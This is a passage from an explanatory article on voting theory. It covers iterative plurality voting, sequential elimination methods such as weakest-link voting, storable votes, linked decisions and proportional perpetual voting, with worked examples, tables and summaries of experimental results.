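If one option is more popular as a first choice than any other, even these effects vanish. Near-ties become exponentially rare as the electorate grows, and so do changes in welfare, good or bad. The average-case results therefore show that catastrophic cases are unusual, but they give no strong reason to expect revisable ballots to help a large group.

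### Finding the Condorcet winner

The process can also be judged by its Condorcet efficiency, which is how often it elects the Condorcet winner when there is one. In *Restricted Manipulation in Iterative Voting*, Grandi, Loreggia and colleagues (2013) simulated 10,000 random profiles, each with five options, 20 to 100 voters and a Condorcet winner. They allowed only simple strategic moves. In one version, voters put their second choice at the top of their ballot unless one of their top two choices was already winning. In the other, voters moved up their favourite among the options that they preferred to the current winner and that could replace it.

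Both versions helped plurality find the Condorcet winner more often, and the second helped more. The improvement was larger in small electorates and levelled off at about 60 voters. The Borda count did not improve.

Mousseau and colleagues have since proved that best responses raise plurality's Condorcet efficiency under two standard models of random preferences, provided there are sufficiently more voters than options. Their proof gives every possible sequence of moves equal weight. The increase comes from near-ties between two options, which the process resolves by a head-to-head comparison that the Condorcet winner always wins.

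In an individual election, a Condorcet winner that leads the honest count can still lose if there are four options, though not if there are three. Mousseau and colleagues give an example with five voters. The Condorcet winner starts with two votes, and each of the other options has one. A voter who ranks the Condorcet winner last switches to a rival, which takes the lead. One of the Condorcet winner's two supporters then switches to another option to stop that rival, and the Condorcet winner can no longer win.

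A larger problem is that a Condorcet winner with few first-choice supporters never gets a chance. Take 100 voters choosing among left, centre and right:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | left | centre | right |
| 40 | right | centre | left |
| 15 | centre | right | left |

Head to head, the centre would beat the left by 55 to 45 and the right by 60 to 40. Yet the left wins the first count when everyone votes honestly, and no single voter can change the result by switching, so that count stands. If the right withdrew, the centre would win, so the presence of a losing option still determines which of the other two comes out ahead. Letting voters revise their ballots therefore does not make plurality meet Arrow's independence condition.

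### When a single vote changes nothing

This problem is typical of large elections, where honest ballots are usually already an equilibrium and best responses therefore change nothing. Mousseau and colleagues calculated that, with three options and every possible vote count equally likely, honest ballots are an equilibrium at least 68% of the time with 10 voters and at least 82% of the time with 20. Best responses can still improve the result of a near-tie in a committee.

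Real voters abandon hopeless candidates even when their own vote is very unlikely to decide anything. One explanation is that they don't treat the published count as exact. In the local-dominance model, which Meir and two co-authors published in 2014, each voter thinks that any option's true score may differ from the published one by up to some number of votes. They change their ballot only if, within that range, the change could help and could not hurt. Plurality voting then converges from any starting point, even if some voters are more uncertain than others. In simulations, more uncertainty led, up to a point, to more strategic moves and better results on most measures, including welfare and Condorcet efficiency. Beyond that point, voters made fewer strategic moves.

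Weigel and colleagues use a different explanation and let all voters revise at once after seeing the same poll. Each voter imagines that every other voter has a tiny chance of casting a ballot different from the one in the poll. The voter then chooses the ballot that is best in the most likely situations where it would make a difference. A tie between the two leaders requires fewer unexpected ballots than bringing a distant third option into contention, so voters concentrate on the leaders.

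They prove that votes stop changing after a single update if the voting starts from honest ballots and the second-placed option is at least four votes ahead of every option below it. In that update, everyone votes for whichever of the two leaders they prefer. With three options, a lead of two votes is enough, or one if the gap between the top two is even. Among the 100 voters above, the centre's 15 supporters switch to the right, which wins by 55 to 45. A runoff between the top two would have given the same result, and the Condorcet winner ends up with no votes.

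Near-ties for second place are rare in large electorates. If voters' preferences are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, the probability that one update is not enough falls at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of voters. If two options are clearly more popular than the rest, it falls exponentially in n.

In the remaining cases the polls may never settle. Weigel and colleagues found a cycle with six voters. Two rank a over c over b, two rank b over c over a, and two rank c first but disagree about second place. The supporters of a and b like c almost as much as their favourite.

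| Round | Votes for a | Votes for b | Votes for c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

After the first poll, the supporters of a and b all move to c as a compromise, while c's supporters leave it for their second choices. In the next round c's supporters return, so everyone votes for c. The supporters of a and b then go back to their favourites, and the cycle starts again.

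In another cycle with six voters, a and b take turns as the sole leader, so the winner depends on when the voting stops. Larger electorates can have longer cycles. In one with 27 voters, the poll results can repeat every five rounds and the full set of ballots every ten, although c leads throughout. Many of these cycles depend on voters reacting at the same time and overshooting. It is not known whether cycles can also occur in this model when voters change their votes one at a time.

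### How people vote in experiments

*A Study of Human Behavior in Online Voting* (Tal, Meir and Gal, 2015) tested the one-at-a-time version on people recruited online in the United States. Groups of three, five or seven chose among three options. The researchers assigned each participant a ranking of the options and paid them 20 cents if their first choice won, 10 cents for their second and nothing for their third. Participants could see everyone's current vote but not each other's rankings. A game ended when nobody had changed their vote for two full rounds, or at a cut-off participants didn't know in advance.

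| Group size | Games that converged | Average number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 3.5 |
| 5 | 89% | 3.4 |
| 7 | 75% | 4.2 |

Nearly all the games that converged ended in an equilibrium, even though the participants were far from perfect strategists. A few voted almost at random, and some always voted for their favourite. The rest made the best response about 60% of the time when it required changing their vote, and more than 90% of the time when it meant keeping it. People who always voted for their favourite earned about as much as those who voted strategically.

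In about half the games, the option that would have won a plurality vote under honest voting also won the final count. When that option was not the Condorcet winner, the groups chose the Condorcet winner more often. This fits the simulations, but the researchers used only two preference profiles of that kind. Kavner and Xia judge the wider experimental literature on welfare to be inconclusive.

### Steering the result through the order or the poll

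The result can depend on who moves first, so whoever controls the order has some control over the result. Mousseau and colleagues give an extreme example with five voters and four options.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | c | d | b |
| 2 | b | a | c | d |
| 3 | c | b | a | d |
| 4 | d | b | a | c |
| 5 | d | c | a | b |

Option d wins the honest count with two votes. From there, the right sequence of best responses can elect any of the four.

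| Final winner | Changes of ballot, in order |
|---|---|
| a | Voter 2 to a |
| b | Voter 3 to b, voter 5 to a, voter 4 to b |
| c | Voter 1 to c, voter 4 to b, voter 5 to c |
| d | Voter 3 to b, voter 1 to d |

Options a, b and c form a majority cycle here, so none of them is the obvious choice. Kavner and Xia suggest that such control might arise in practice if a voting website had a virtual assistant that recommended when each user should log in and update their vote.

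Someone who chooses the order in which voters change their ballots faces limits that an agenda setter in pairwise voting doesn't. No sequence can elect an option that loses to every other option head to head, and with three options at most two can win. In random elections with 5 to 15 voters where somebody wanted to change their ballot, the average number of possible winners was below 1.6. Finding a sequence that elects a particular option is NP-complete in general, but this offers little protection in a group as small as five.

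Someone who publishes the poll may have more power. In the model of Weigel and colleagues, voters choose between the two options that clearly lead the poll. An honest first poll of the 100 voters in the earlier example leads to a win for the right. Suppose a dishonest pollster instead reports 45 votes for the left, 35 for the centre and 20 for the right. Everyone then chooses between the left and the centre, and the centre wins by 55 to 45. The pollster can report the next poll honestly, because it will show support only for the left and the centre, and nobody will have a reason to change their ballot again.

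The lie helps the Condorcet winner here, but a pollster could use the same method for any purpose. If three equally large groups hold the rankings in Condorcet's cycle, the pollster can choose the winner, just as the chair of the three-member committee could. A poll that puts a and b in front elects a, one that puts b and c in front elects b, and one that puts c and a in front elects c.

People seem to respond to polls in roughly the way this requires. In a separate experiment, Tal and colleagues showed participants a poll of up to about 10,000 voters, then had them vote once. Among those who did not vote randomly or always for their favourite, between 64% and 73% switched to their second choice when their favourite was last in the poll. When their favourite was second, only 70% stuck with it, and many of the others voted for the leader, although this lowered their expected payment. The order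 of the options mattered far more than the margins between them, so a false poll may need only a few changed numbers to work.

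## Repeated ballots that remove one candidate at a time

When voters can revise plurality ballots, a compromise candidate with few first-choice supporters may never gain a vote, because no candidate is removed between ballots. Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2009) showed in *Multi-stage voting, sequential elimination and Condorcet consistency* that under procedures that remove one candidate after every ballot, voters who look ahead will elect the Condorcet winner if there is one.

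The simplest of these procedures is weakest link voting. All voters vote simultaneously, each for one candidate, and the candidate with the fewest votes drops out. A fixed order of the candidates settles ties. The voters then vote again on the remaining candidates, and repeat this until one is left. Conservative members of the British parliament used roughly this method in 2001 and 2005 to cut the leadership candidates to two, and the party's wider membership then chose between them.

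Instant-runoff voting also removes the candidate with the fewest first-choice votes in each round, but voters rank all the candidates once, and officials use those rankings in every count. If everybody votes honestly, both methods elect the same candidate. When voters cast a new ballot in each round, however, they can switch away from a candidate who is still in the contest. This happened in the vote for the host of the 2012 Olympic Games, which *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting* (Bag, Sabourian and Winter, 2005) reproduces.

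| City | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 22 | 27 | 39 | 54 |
| Paris | 21 | 25 | 33 | 50 |
| Madrid | 20 | 32 | 31 | – |
| New York | 19 | 16 | – | – |
| Moscow | 15 | – | – | – |

New York lost three votes after Moscow was eliminated, and Madrid lost one after New York was eliminated. In an instant-runoff count, a remaining candidate cannot lose votes. The press concluded that some voters had changed their minds about Madrid, but Bag and colleagues point out that strategic voters with fixed preferences could produce the same counts.

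### Seven voters who look ahead

Suppose seven voters choose among three candidates.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | a | c |
| 2 | c | b | a |

If everyone votes honestly in a single round of plurality voting, a wins with three votes, while b and c get two each. But b is the Condorcet winner, because it beats a by four to three and c by five to two.

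Under weakest link voting, the voters can work out what will happen in the last round before they cast their first ballots.

| Final pair | Winner | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| a and b | b | 4 to 3 |
| b and c | b | 5 to 2 |
| a and c | a | 5 to 2 |

Candidate b wins if it survives the first round, and otherwise a wins. The first round is therefore a choice between a and b, and the four supporters of b and c prefer b to a. Voting for b may keep it in the race and cannot hurt them, so all four vote for it. With four of the seven votes, b cannot finish last. If the other three voters choose a, then c drops out and b beats a in the final.

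Honest voting would have left b and c tied for last place, and the tie-break would have decided whether a or b won. To avoid this, c's supporters have to abandon their favourite in the first round, so the procedure is not strategy-proof. It relies on an equilibrium among voters who expect each other to vote sensibly in later rounds.

### The general result

The same reasoning works with more candidates, as Bag, Sabourian and Winter (2007) prove in a later version of *Sequential Elimination vs. Instantaneous Voting*. A Condorcet winner that reaches the final pair always wins. Suppose it also wins whenever it is among the last three. With four candidates left, it will win if it survives the round, and some particular rival will win if it doesn't. A majority prefers the Condorcet winner to that rival, so that majority votes for it and it survives. The argument then extends to five candidates,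 six, and so on.

The proof assumes that voters have strict preferences and know each other's rankings. Their strategies must form an equilibrium from every point the voting could reach, including points it never reaches. Given how the later rounds will go, voters also may not cast a vote if another vote would sometimes give them a better result and never a worse one. This excludes equilibria in which everybody votes for an unpopular candidate only because no single voter can change the result.

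Votes must also depend only on which candidates remain, not on earlier counts. Otherwise the rival who wins after the Condorcet winner's removal could depend on exactly how people voted, and voters in each round would no longer be choosing between two known results. Bag and colleagues show that voters will meet this condition if they prefer a simpler strategy whenever a more complicated one gains them nothing. The condition is unnecessary if officials keep the counts secret and announce only who has dropped out.

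Weakest link voting provably has an equilibrium if the number of voters is at least one less than twice the number of candidates. Five voters are therefore enough for three candidates, and nineteen are enough for ten.

The result also covers repeated Borda counts and repeated approval votes, in which voters approve as many candidates as they like, short of all of them. It depends on a majority being able to protect any candidate by giving it their best score. Repeated veto voting does not guarantee this protection. Suppose there are five voters and three candidates, and two of the voters veto candidate c. The other three voters can be sure of saving c only if they all veto the same rival, and they may fail to coordinate.

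*Selecting the Condorcet Winner* (2008) shows that when voters are strategic, multi-stage runoffs also elect the Condorcet winner under mild conditions, and so do binary voting trees, in which every round offers only two choices. The amendment procedure with a fixed list of proposals is one such tree. Looking ahead is easier in a binary tree, because each vote leads to one of two eventual winners and voters can choose the one they prefer. When a round has three or more candidates, the best vote may depend on how everybody else votes.

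### Why voters need fresh ballots

An example with nine voters, adapted from Bag and colleagues, shows what goes wrong when people have to rank the candidates once.

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a | b | c | d |
| 3 | c | b | a | d |
| 3 | d | b | c | a |

Candidate b is every voter's second choice and beats each rival by six votes to three. If everyone votes honestly in an instant runoff, b gets no first-choice votes and drops out first. If the tie-break then removes d, c wins. A single voter who moved b to the top would give it only one first-choice vote, so it would still finish last. Honest ballots are therefore an equilibrium in which b, the Condorcet winner, loses.

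When voters cast a new ballot in each round, they can see that c will win if b drops out. Six of them prefer b to c, so they vote for b in the first round and keep it in the contest.

Ranking b first on an instant-runoff ballot is riskier than voting for b in an early round of repeated ballots, because the ranking also applies in later counts. Suppose a voter prefers a to b, and four of the other eight voters rank a first while four rank b first. This voter's ballot decides the election, so ranking b first would elect b. With a new ballot in each round, the same voter could help b through an early round and still vote for a in the final.

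The Condorcet winner can lose if voters hand in complete plans for all the rounds at once. Bag and colleagues suggested this scheme in their 2005 draft as a way to avoid the extra meetings, but proved in the 2007 version that it can fail in this way. Under the scheme, nobody votes again after a removal, and the round-by-round reasoning no longer excludes combinations of plans that work badly.

Most familiar single-ballot rules have the same weakness when voters are strategic. One is the Copeland rule, which scores each candidate by head-to-head wins minus losses and always elects the Condorcet winner when voters rank candidates honestly.

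### Why only one candidate should leave at a time

When a ballot removes several candidates at once, even a candidate whom most voters rank first can lose. In an example from Bag and colleagues, three voters use a runoff between the top two candidates.

| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice | First-round vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | d | b | c | b |
| 2 | a | b | c | d | c |
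| 3 | c | d | b | a | d |

Ties go to b first, then c, then d, then a. Candidates b and c therefore reach the runoff, and b wins two to one. Voters 1 and 2 both rank a first, but neither can gain by being the only one to vote for a. If voter 1 did, c and d would advance and c, voter 1's worst result, would win. If voter 2 did, b and d would advance and d, voter 2's worst result, would win.

When each round removes one candidate, voters know who will win if the Condorcet winner is removed. If a round removes two candidates, the result also depends on who else is removed, so a voter may give up on the Condorcet winner and use their ballot to influence that second removal.

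Stopping as soon as a candidate has a majority causes a similar problem. Suppose three voters rank a over b over c, three rank b over c over a, and three rank a over c over b. Candidate a is the first choice of six voters. But if the second and third groups both vote for c in the first round, c wins immediately with six votes, and no single voter can prevent it. Votes for Olympic host cities also stop once a city has a majority, although no city had one before the final round in the 2012 contest.

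### When there is no Condorcet winner

Even without a Condorcet winner, removing candidates one at a time guarantees a winner from the top cycle, the set of candidates that can each reach every other candidate through a chain of majority victories. For example, if a beats b and b beats c, then a reaches c even if c beats a head to head. In Condorcet's three-voter profile, all three options belong to the top cycle. When there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member.

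This guarantee rules out some very bad results. Bag and colleagues describe an election with six candidates in which all five voters prefer each of a, b and c to each of d, e and f. Both plurality voting and a top-two runoff have equilibria that elect d. Removing candidates one at a time cannot elect d in equilibrium, because d is outside the top cycle.

The guarantee is weaker when the top cycle is large. In McKelvey's model of policies with several dimensions, it contains virtually every policy. It may even contain a candidate whom everybody likes less than another one. Bag and colleagues give an example with nine voters:

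| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice | Fourth choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a | b | d | c |
| 3 | c | a | b | d |
| 3 | d | c | a | b |

Every voter prefers a to b. In one equilibrium, however, b wins. The voters expect the first removal to decide the election as follows:

| First candidate removed | Eventual winner |
|---|---|
| a | b |
| b | a |
| c | a |
| d | c |

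The first group votes for d, because d's removal would elect c, their last choice. The other groups want d removed first, and the second group votes for c while the third votes for b. Nobody votes for a, so a is removed, and b goes on to win. If one voter switched to a, it would have only one vote and would still be removed.

This cannot happen with three candidates and an odd number of voters. Pairwise votes in a fixed order also avoid it, but they give influence to whoever chooses the order. Weakest link voting treats the candidates alike except when breaking a tie.

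### When voters do not look ahead

If voters simply support their favourite in every round, a candidate can lose by becoming more popular. Here is an election with 17 honest voters:

| Number of voters | Original ranking | New ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | a, b, c | a, b, c |
| 5 | c, a, b | c, a, b |
| 4 | b, c, a | b, c, a |
| 2 | b, a, c | a, b, c |

Candidates a and b start with six votes each, and c has five. Candidate c drops out, and a beats b by eleven to six. If two of b's supporters move a from second place to first, a has eight votes, c has five and b has four, so b drops out instead. Its remaining supporters turn to c, which beats a by nine to eight. The extra support makes a lose because its opponent in the final is now c instead of b.

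A voting rule is monotonic if moving the winner up on some ballots, with nothing else changed, never makes that candidate lose. Smith (1973) studied runoffs based on point scores in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2024) report in *A Unified Framework of Multi-Stage Multi-Winner Voting* that all such runoffs fail monotonicity. The Borda count is monotonic as a single vote, but not when it is used to remove candidates one by one. This problem disappears if voters look ahead and there is a Condorcet winner, because moving that candidate up leaves it the Condorcet winner.

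Honest voting can also eliminate the compromise candidate in the first round. In the earlier electorate of 100, the centre is the Condorcet winner but has the fewest first-choice supporters, so honest weakest link voting removes the centre first and the right wins. To prevent this, the left's supporters must realise that their candidate would lose a final against the right, and vote for the centre in the first round. If they overestimate the left's chances and vote for the left instead, the right, their last choice, wins.

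Whether a Condorcet winner survives depends on the scoring method. Baldwin's rule removes the candidate with the lowest Borda score in each round. Narodytska and Walsh note in *Manipulating Two Stage Voting Rules* that a Condorcet winner never has the lowest Borda score, so it always survives if voters rank honestly. Voters need no foresight for this, although Baldwin's rule isn't monotonic either.

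### Time, information and the papal conclave

Looking ahead becomes harder as the number of candidates grows. Ten candidates require nine ballots, and 1,013 different sets of two or more candidates could remain at some stage. Voters would need to know one another's preferences well enough to predict the winner from any set that matters to their next vote. Bag and colleagues recommend the method mainly for important decisions with few candidates, where the burden of extra ballots is small.

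Removing one candidate per round at least limits the number of ballots. A papal conclave also holds a new ballot each round, but ordinary rounds remove nobody. The May 2025 conclave had 133 cardinals, and a candidate needed two-thirds of the vote, or 89 votes, according to Wooden (2025), in *Some popes were elected unanimously, but ‘acclamation’ isn’t an option now*. Any 45 cardinals could therefore block an election for as long as they stayed united. The cardinals also couldn't reason backwards from the last round, because they didn't know which round would be last.

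Under the rules John Paul II issued in 1996, after a long series of failed ballots, an absolute majority of the cardinals could decide to let an absolute majority elect the pope (Holy See, 2007). With 133 cardinals, 67 who were willing to wait could have elected their candidate without persuading anyone else. Benedict XVI removed this option in 2007. After a long deadlock, the cardinals now choose between the two leading candidates, but the winner still needs two-thirds of the votes, so the voting may still continue indefinitely.

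## Votes budgeted across many decisions

Most committees settle a long series of different questions, usually by a separate majority vote on each. Suppose 100 people have to make ten yes-or-no decisions, and a bloc of 60 always votes against a bloc of 40. Under majority rule, the 60 win all ten, and the 40 never get the result they voted for.

Majority rule also takes no account of how much each decision matters to people. The 40 may care intensely about three decisions that hardly matter to the 60, and ten yes-or-no ballots cannot show this. Voters could show it if they had to give up influence on one decision to gain it on another.

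### Saving votes for later

Casella (2005), in *Storable votes*, proposed giving each committee member one new vote at every meeting, to cast or save. A member who sits out the first two decisions can then cast up to three votes on the third. The side with more votes wins. Casella had in mind bodies such as the Governing Council of the European Central Bank, which regularly decides whether to change interest rates.

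Take two members and two decisions. Each member knows how much the current decision matters to them, on a scale from 0 to 1, but not how much the next one will. With ordinary votes, each gets their way three-quarters of the time, because they agree half the time and toss a coin otherwise. With storable votes, if the other member is equally likely to cast or save, the chances are as follows:

| What the member does with the first vote | Chance of getting their way now | Chance next time |
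|---|---|---|
| Casts it | 7/8 | 5/8 |
| Saves it | 5/8 | 7/8 |

Casting the vote adds a quarter to the chance of winning now and takes a quarter off the chance of winning later. A member should therefore cast it if the current decision matters more than the next one will on average. If every intensity is equally likely, the cut-off is 0.5. Both members then win more often when they care more.

With two members, this is the best strategy whatever the other member does. In larger committees the best strategy depends on what the others do, and the scheme can do harm. Casella calculated that over two decisions with evenly spread intensities, storable votes beat ordinary voting for every committee size except three and five. In a committee of three, one member may reach the last meeting with two votes while the others have one each. Everybody casts all their remaining votes at that meeting, so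 the member with two has an even chance of overruling the other two, even on a decision that member hardly cares about. Casella's analysis suggests that the problem fades with more members, a longer series of decisions or less polarised preferences.

In *An experimental study of storable votes*, Casella, Gelman and Palfrey (2006) tested the idea on 182 students at Caltech and UCLA. Groups of two, three or six voted on two or three proposals in a row. Each student had one regular vote per proposal, plus a stock of bonus votes equal to the number of proposals. Before each vote, a computer gave every student a random whole number between −100 and 100. Its sign determined which side the student was on, and its size set what they would earn if that side won. All but one of the sessions repeated this series of votes 30 times, with new groups each time.

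The researchers scored the results on a scale from 0, for settling every disagreement by coin toss, to 100, for the side with more at stake always winning. Storable votes scored 38 points higher than ordinary voting in groups of two and 4 points higher in groups of six, but 3 points lower in groups of three. These results were very close to the theory's predictions because nearly all the students cast more votes when more was at stake, even though few followed the theory's strategy. In groups of two with two proposals, for example, that strategy never involves casting exactly two votes, but many students did so when the stakes were middling.

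The random numbers left nobody in a permanent minority, so the experiment doesn't show how the bloc of 40 would fare. Storable votes give a minority a chance to win the decisions it cares about, but don't guarantee it. If all 100 people get ten votes each to spend across the ten decisions, and the 60 spread theirs evenly, they cast 60 on each decision. The 40 can then win four decisions by casting 100 votes on each, or even six by casting 61 on each. But if the 60 guess which four the minority has chosen, they can cast 101 votes on each of those and use their remaining 196 to win the other six, where the minority has no votes left.

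### Limiting how often voters can claim to care

Jackson and Sonnenschein (2005), in *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions*, which appeared in *Econometrica* in 2007, limit how often each voter can report a strong preference. In their simplest example, two voters face two yes-or-no decisions. Each preference is equally likely to be for or against, and equally likely to be strong (worth 2 to the voter if they get their way) or weak (worth 1). Suppose the preferences turn out like this:

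| Voter | Decision 1 | Decision 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For, strong | For, weak |
| 2 | Against, weak | Against, strong |

If the two voters vote separately on each decision, both votes are tied, and settling them by coin toss gives each voter 1.5 on average. A quarter of the time, each voter wins only the decision they care less about, and both would rather swap. Asking voters how strongly they feel doesn't help when there is only one decision, because everybody would answer "strongly".

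The linking mechanism makes each voter mark one decision as strong and the other as weak. When the voters disagree, a strong mark beats a weak one, and a coin toss settles equal marks. Voter 1 marks decision 1 as strong and voter 2 marks decision 2 as strong, so each is certain to get a payoff of 2. Voter 1 wouldn't gain by swapping the marks. Voter 1 doesn't know voter 2's preferences, so she expects a strong mark to help equally on either decision. She therefore does better to use it where a win is worth more.

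The marks are misleading when a voter cares equally about both decisions and has to choose between them at random. In an extended version from 2004, Jackson and Sonnenschein calculate the effect in cases where the voters disagree and one cares more. The voter who cares less wins half the time when the votes are separate and a quarter of the time when two decisions are linked.

Linking more decisions reduces it further. With 12 decisions, each voter has to report each of the four possible preferences (for or against, strong or weak) exactly three times. A voter's true preferences will rarely fit this pattern, so the requirement forces some false reports, but their share shrinks roughly as 1/√K as the number of decisions K grows.

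Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem applies to any decision problem with a finite number of options and possible preferences, not just yes-or-no votes. The target rule must be efficient in advance, meaning that no other rule would raise one voter's expected utility without lowering someone else's. Voters face K copies of the problem, and their reports must match the expected frequency of each preference. As K grows, there is an equilibrium in which voters are as honest as the limits allow and the chance of departing from the target on any decision falls to zero. All other equilibria give voters the same average utility in the limit, and the gains from colluding vanish. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, loosened a bound in the original paper's definition of near-honesty, and the theorem still holds.

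The theorem needs strong assumptions:

- Preferences are independent across voters and across decisions.
- A voter's total utility is the sum of their utilities from the separate decisions.
- The designer knows how often each preference occurs.
- If the decisions come one after another, voters care almost as much about later ones as about earlier ones.

Voters need to know very little, because anyone who reports as honestly as possible gets close to the target utility, whatever the others do. This guarantee is weaker than strategy-proofness, because a voter may still gain a little by lying when K is finite.

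Storable votes and linking both reveal how strongly voters care by making them choose which decisions to claim strong preferences on. Each voter only compares their own decisions with one another, so both methods avoid the comparison between people that Arrow distrusted. As a result, someone who cares more than everybody else about every decision gets no extra influence.

For the ten decisions, the target rule could add up the reported strengths. If the 40 reported a strong preference on a decision and the 60 a weak one, the minority would win it by 80 to 60. If each bloc cared strongly about a random half of the decisions, the minority would win two or three of the ten on average. But the members of a bloc share their preferences, so the theorem's assumption of independence fails in this case.

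### Giving past losers more weight

Another approach, which Martin Lackner introduced in 2020 as perpetual voting, is to keep a record of who has lost. In each round, voters approve as many options as they like, and the rule picks a winner based on the current ballots and the history of earlier rounds. *Optimal bounds for dissatisfaction in perpetual voting* (2025) describes one family of rules that gives each voter a weight that depends on how often they have lost, and elects the option whose supporters have the most total weight.

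Giving extra weight to voters who lost earlier rounds doesn't guarantee each group its fair share. *Perpetual Voting* (2021) found that few of the rules it examined were proportional, even in very simple series of decisions. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2023) therefore start with guarantees of proportionality and look for rules that meet them.

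A group agrees in a round if all its members approve the same option. Suppose there are n voters, and a group of at least ℓ × n/k members agrees in k rounds, where ℓ is a whole number. Proportional justified representation (PJR) requires that in at least ℓ rounds, someone in the group approves the decision. Extended justified representation (EJR) requires that at least one member approves ℓ decisions, so it is not enough for a different member to approve each time. Both have weak versions that protect only groups that agree in every round.

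For the ten decisions, n/k is 100/10, or 10, so the bloc of 40 is entitled to four decisions and the bloc of 60 to six. If the 40 agreed on only five of the decisions, n/k would be 20 and they would be entitled to two.

Sequential Phragmén, a rule based on a nineteenth-century proposal for Swedish elections, produces this split without using information about later rounds. It assigns points for each decision to the voters who approve it, and picks the option that leaves its supporters with the lowest running total. If each decision carries 120 points, a win adds two points to the total of each voter in the bloc of 60 and three to that of each voter in the bloc of 40. The table shows what each member's total would be if their bloc won the round. The bloc with the lower total wins, and ties go to the larger bloc.

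| Decision | Member of the 60 | Member of the 40 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | The 60 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | The 40 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 | The 60 |
| 4 | 6 | 6 | The 60 |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | The 40 |
| 6 | 8 | 9 | The 60 |
| 7 | 10 | 9 | The 40 |
| 8 | 10 | 12 | The 60 |
| 9 | 12 | 12 | The 60 |
| 10 | 14 | 12 | The 40 |

The Method of Equal Shares reaches the same split in a different order, but requires knowing the number of decisions in advance. Every voter starts with a budget of 1, and each decision costs 10. Paying for a decision takes a sixth of each voter's budget among the 60 and a quarter among the 40, and the rule picks the option with the lower cost per supporter. The 60 therefore win the first six decisions and run out of money, and the 40 win the last four.

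Proportional Approval Voting needs all the ballots in advance. It gives each voter a score of 1 for the first decision they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and chooses the series of decisions with the highest total score. The 40 voters again win four decisions.

The rules differ when groups overlap or agree only some of the time. Chandak and colleagues prove that Sequential Phragmén meets PJR but not even weak EJR. Equal Shares meets weak EJR but not PJR, because it can fail a small group that agrees only in the early rounds, while a larger bloc still has budget left. Proportional Approval Voting meets all four guarantees. Chandak and colleagues also cite a proof by Elkind and others that no rule can guarantee full EJR without using future ballots.

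AIhub's *Proportional aggregation of preferences for sequential decision making* (2024) describes a test of the rules on data from the Moral Machine, a survey about dilemmas facing self-driving cars. Each country had its own model, trained to predict the judgements of people there, and these models then voted. A single model trained on answers from every country behaved much like majority voting. The proportional rules spread satisfaction more equally, and average satisfaction fell only slightly.

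Some groups would rather have one consistent policy than take turns. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) distinguishes rules that produce a single scoring formula for repeated use from rules that combine preferences separately for each decision. It also describes a rule that Lederer proposed in 2025, under which voters who make up any given fraction of the group agree with roughly that fraction of the pairwise comparisons in the group's ranking. For the bloc of 40, that would be about 40% of the comparisons.

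### What can go wrong

Proportional rules treat every decision as equally important. Under Sequential Phragmén, the 40 win decisions 2, 5, 7 and 10, whether or not they care about them. A chair who sides with the majority can put minor questions in those places. Under Equal Shares, the chair can put the important questions first to the same end.

The chair can also add questions. Suppose the chair adds ten on which all 100 people agree. The 40 are now entitled to eight of the twenty decisions, and the unanimous ones alone give them ten, so the guarantees would allow the 60 to win every contested decision. To rule this out, Lackner proposed a further requirement that rounds with an option that satisfies everyone should not affect the other rounds. Rules whose weights depend only on past losses meet this requirement, because nobody loses a unanimous vote.

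Storable votes raise a similar problem, since the best time to use a vote depends on which decisions come next. In *Agenda control as a cheap talk game*, Casella (2011) studies a committee whose members each have one bonus vote, and treats the agenda as cheap talk, meaning a message that has no direct effect on the sender's payoff.

All these schemes work best when the decisions don't depend on each other. Suppose a council votes on a new stadium and then on the road to it. If the majority wins the first vote and the minority blocks the road, the town gets a stadium with no road to it. Chandak and colleagues suggest that voters can adjust their later ballots to fit earlier decisions if the rule decides one round at a time.

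Linking also works less well when a voter's preferences are similar across decisions. If they are identical, the voter has nothing to trade, so linking brings no benefit. If preferences are correlated between voters, honest reporting no longer guarantees the target utility, and bad equilibria may appear.

A rule that compensates losers also gives people a reason to pretend that they have lost. *Free-Riding in Multi-Issue Decisions* (Lackner, Maly and Nardi, 2023) gives an example with three voters and two decisions. Everyone approves option a in the first decision, and in the second, voters 1, 2 and 3 approve x, y and z respectively. A rule that maximises the number of wins of the least satisfied voter might choose a and then x. If voter 2 pretends to oppose a, option a still wins, but the rule now has to choose y to give every voter a recorded win, so voter 2 gets what they want in both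 decisions.

Lackner and colleagues prove that this trick can work under every rule in the two broad families they study, except the rule that picks the option with the most approvals each time. Under that rule, the 40 were overruled ten times.

Free-riding can also backfire when a rule settles decisions one at a time. In an example with five voters and five decisions, a voter who falsely opposes a sure winner gains the third decision but loses the fourth and fifth, ending up with two wins instead of three. To know whether lying will help, a voter must know everyone's preferences on all the decisions, including future ones, and even then the calculation is hard in general. In simulations, free-riders gained more often than they lost, but the risk of losing was still significant.

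## Discussion between two votes: Deliberative Polls

Storable votes and extra weight for past losers change how much influence people have on a decision, but not what they want. A group can instead hold a discussion between two votes, so that the second vote combines preferences that the discussion has changed. If the members' preferences become single-peaked, this gets the group around Arrow's theorem even if they still disagree.

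### Coal, gas and wind

Suppose a town has to choose between coal, natural gas and wind power. Coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) uses these fuels to show how options can form a line, with coal on the left, gas in the middle and wind on the right.

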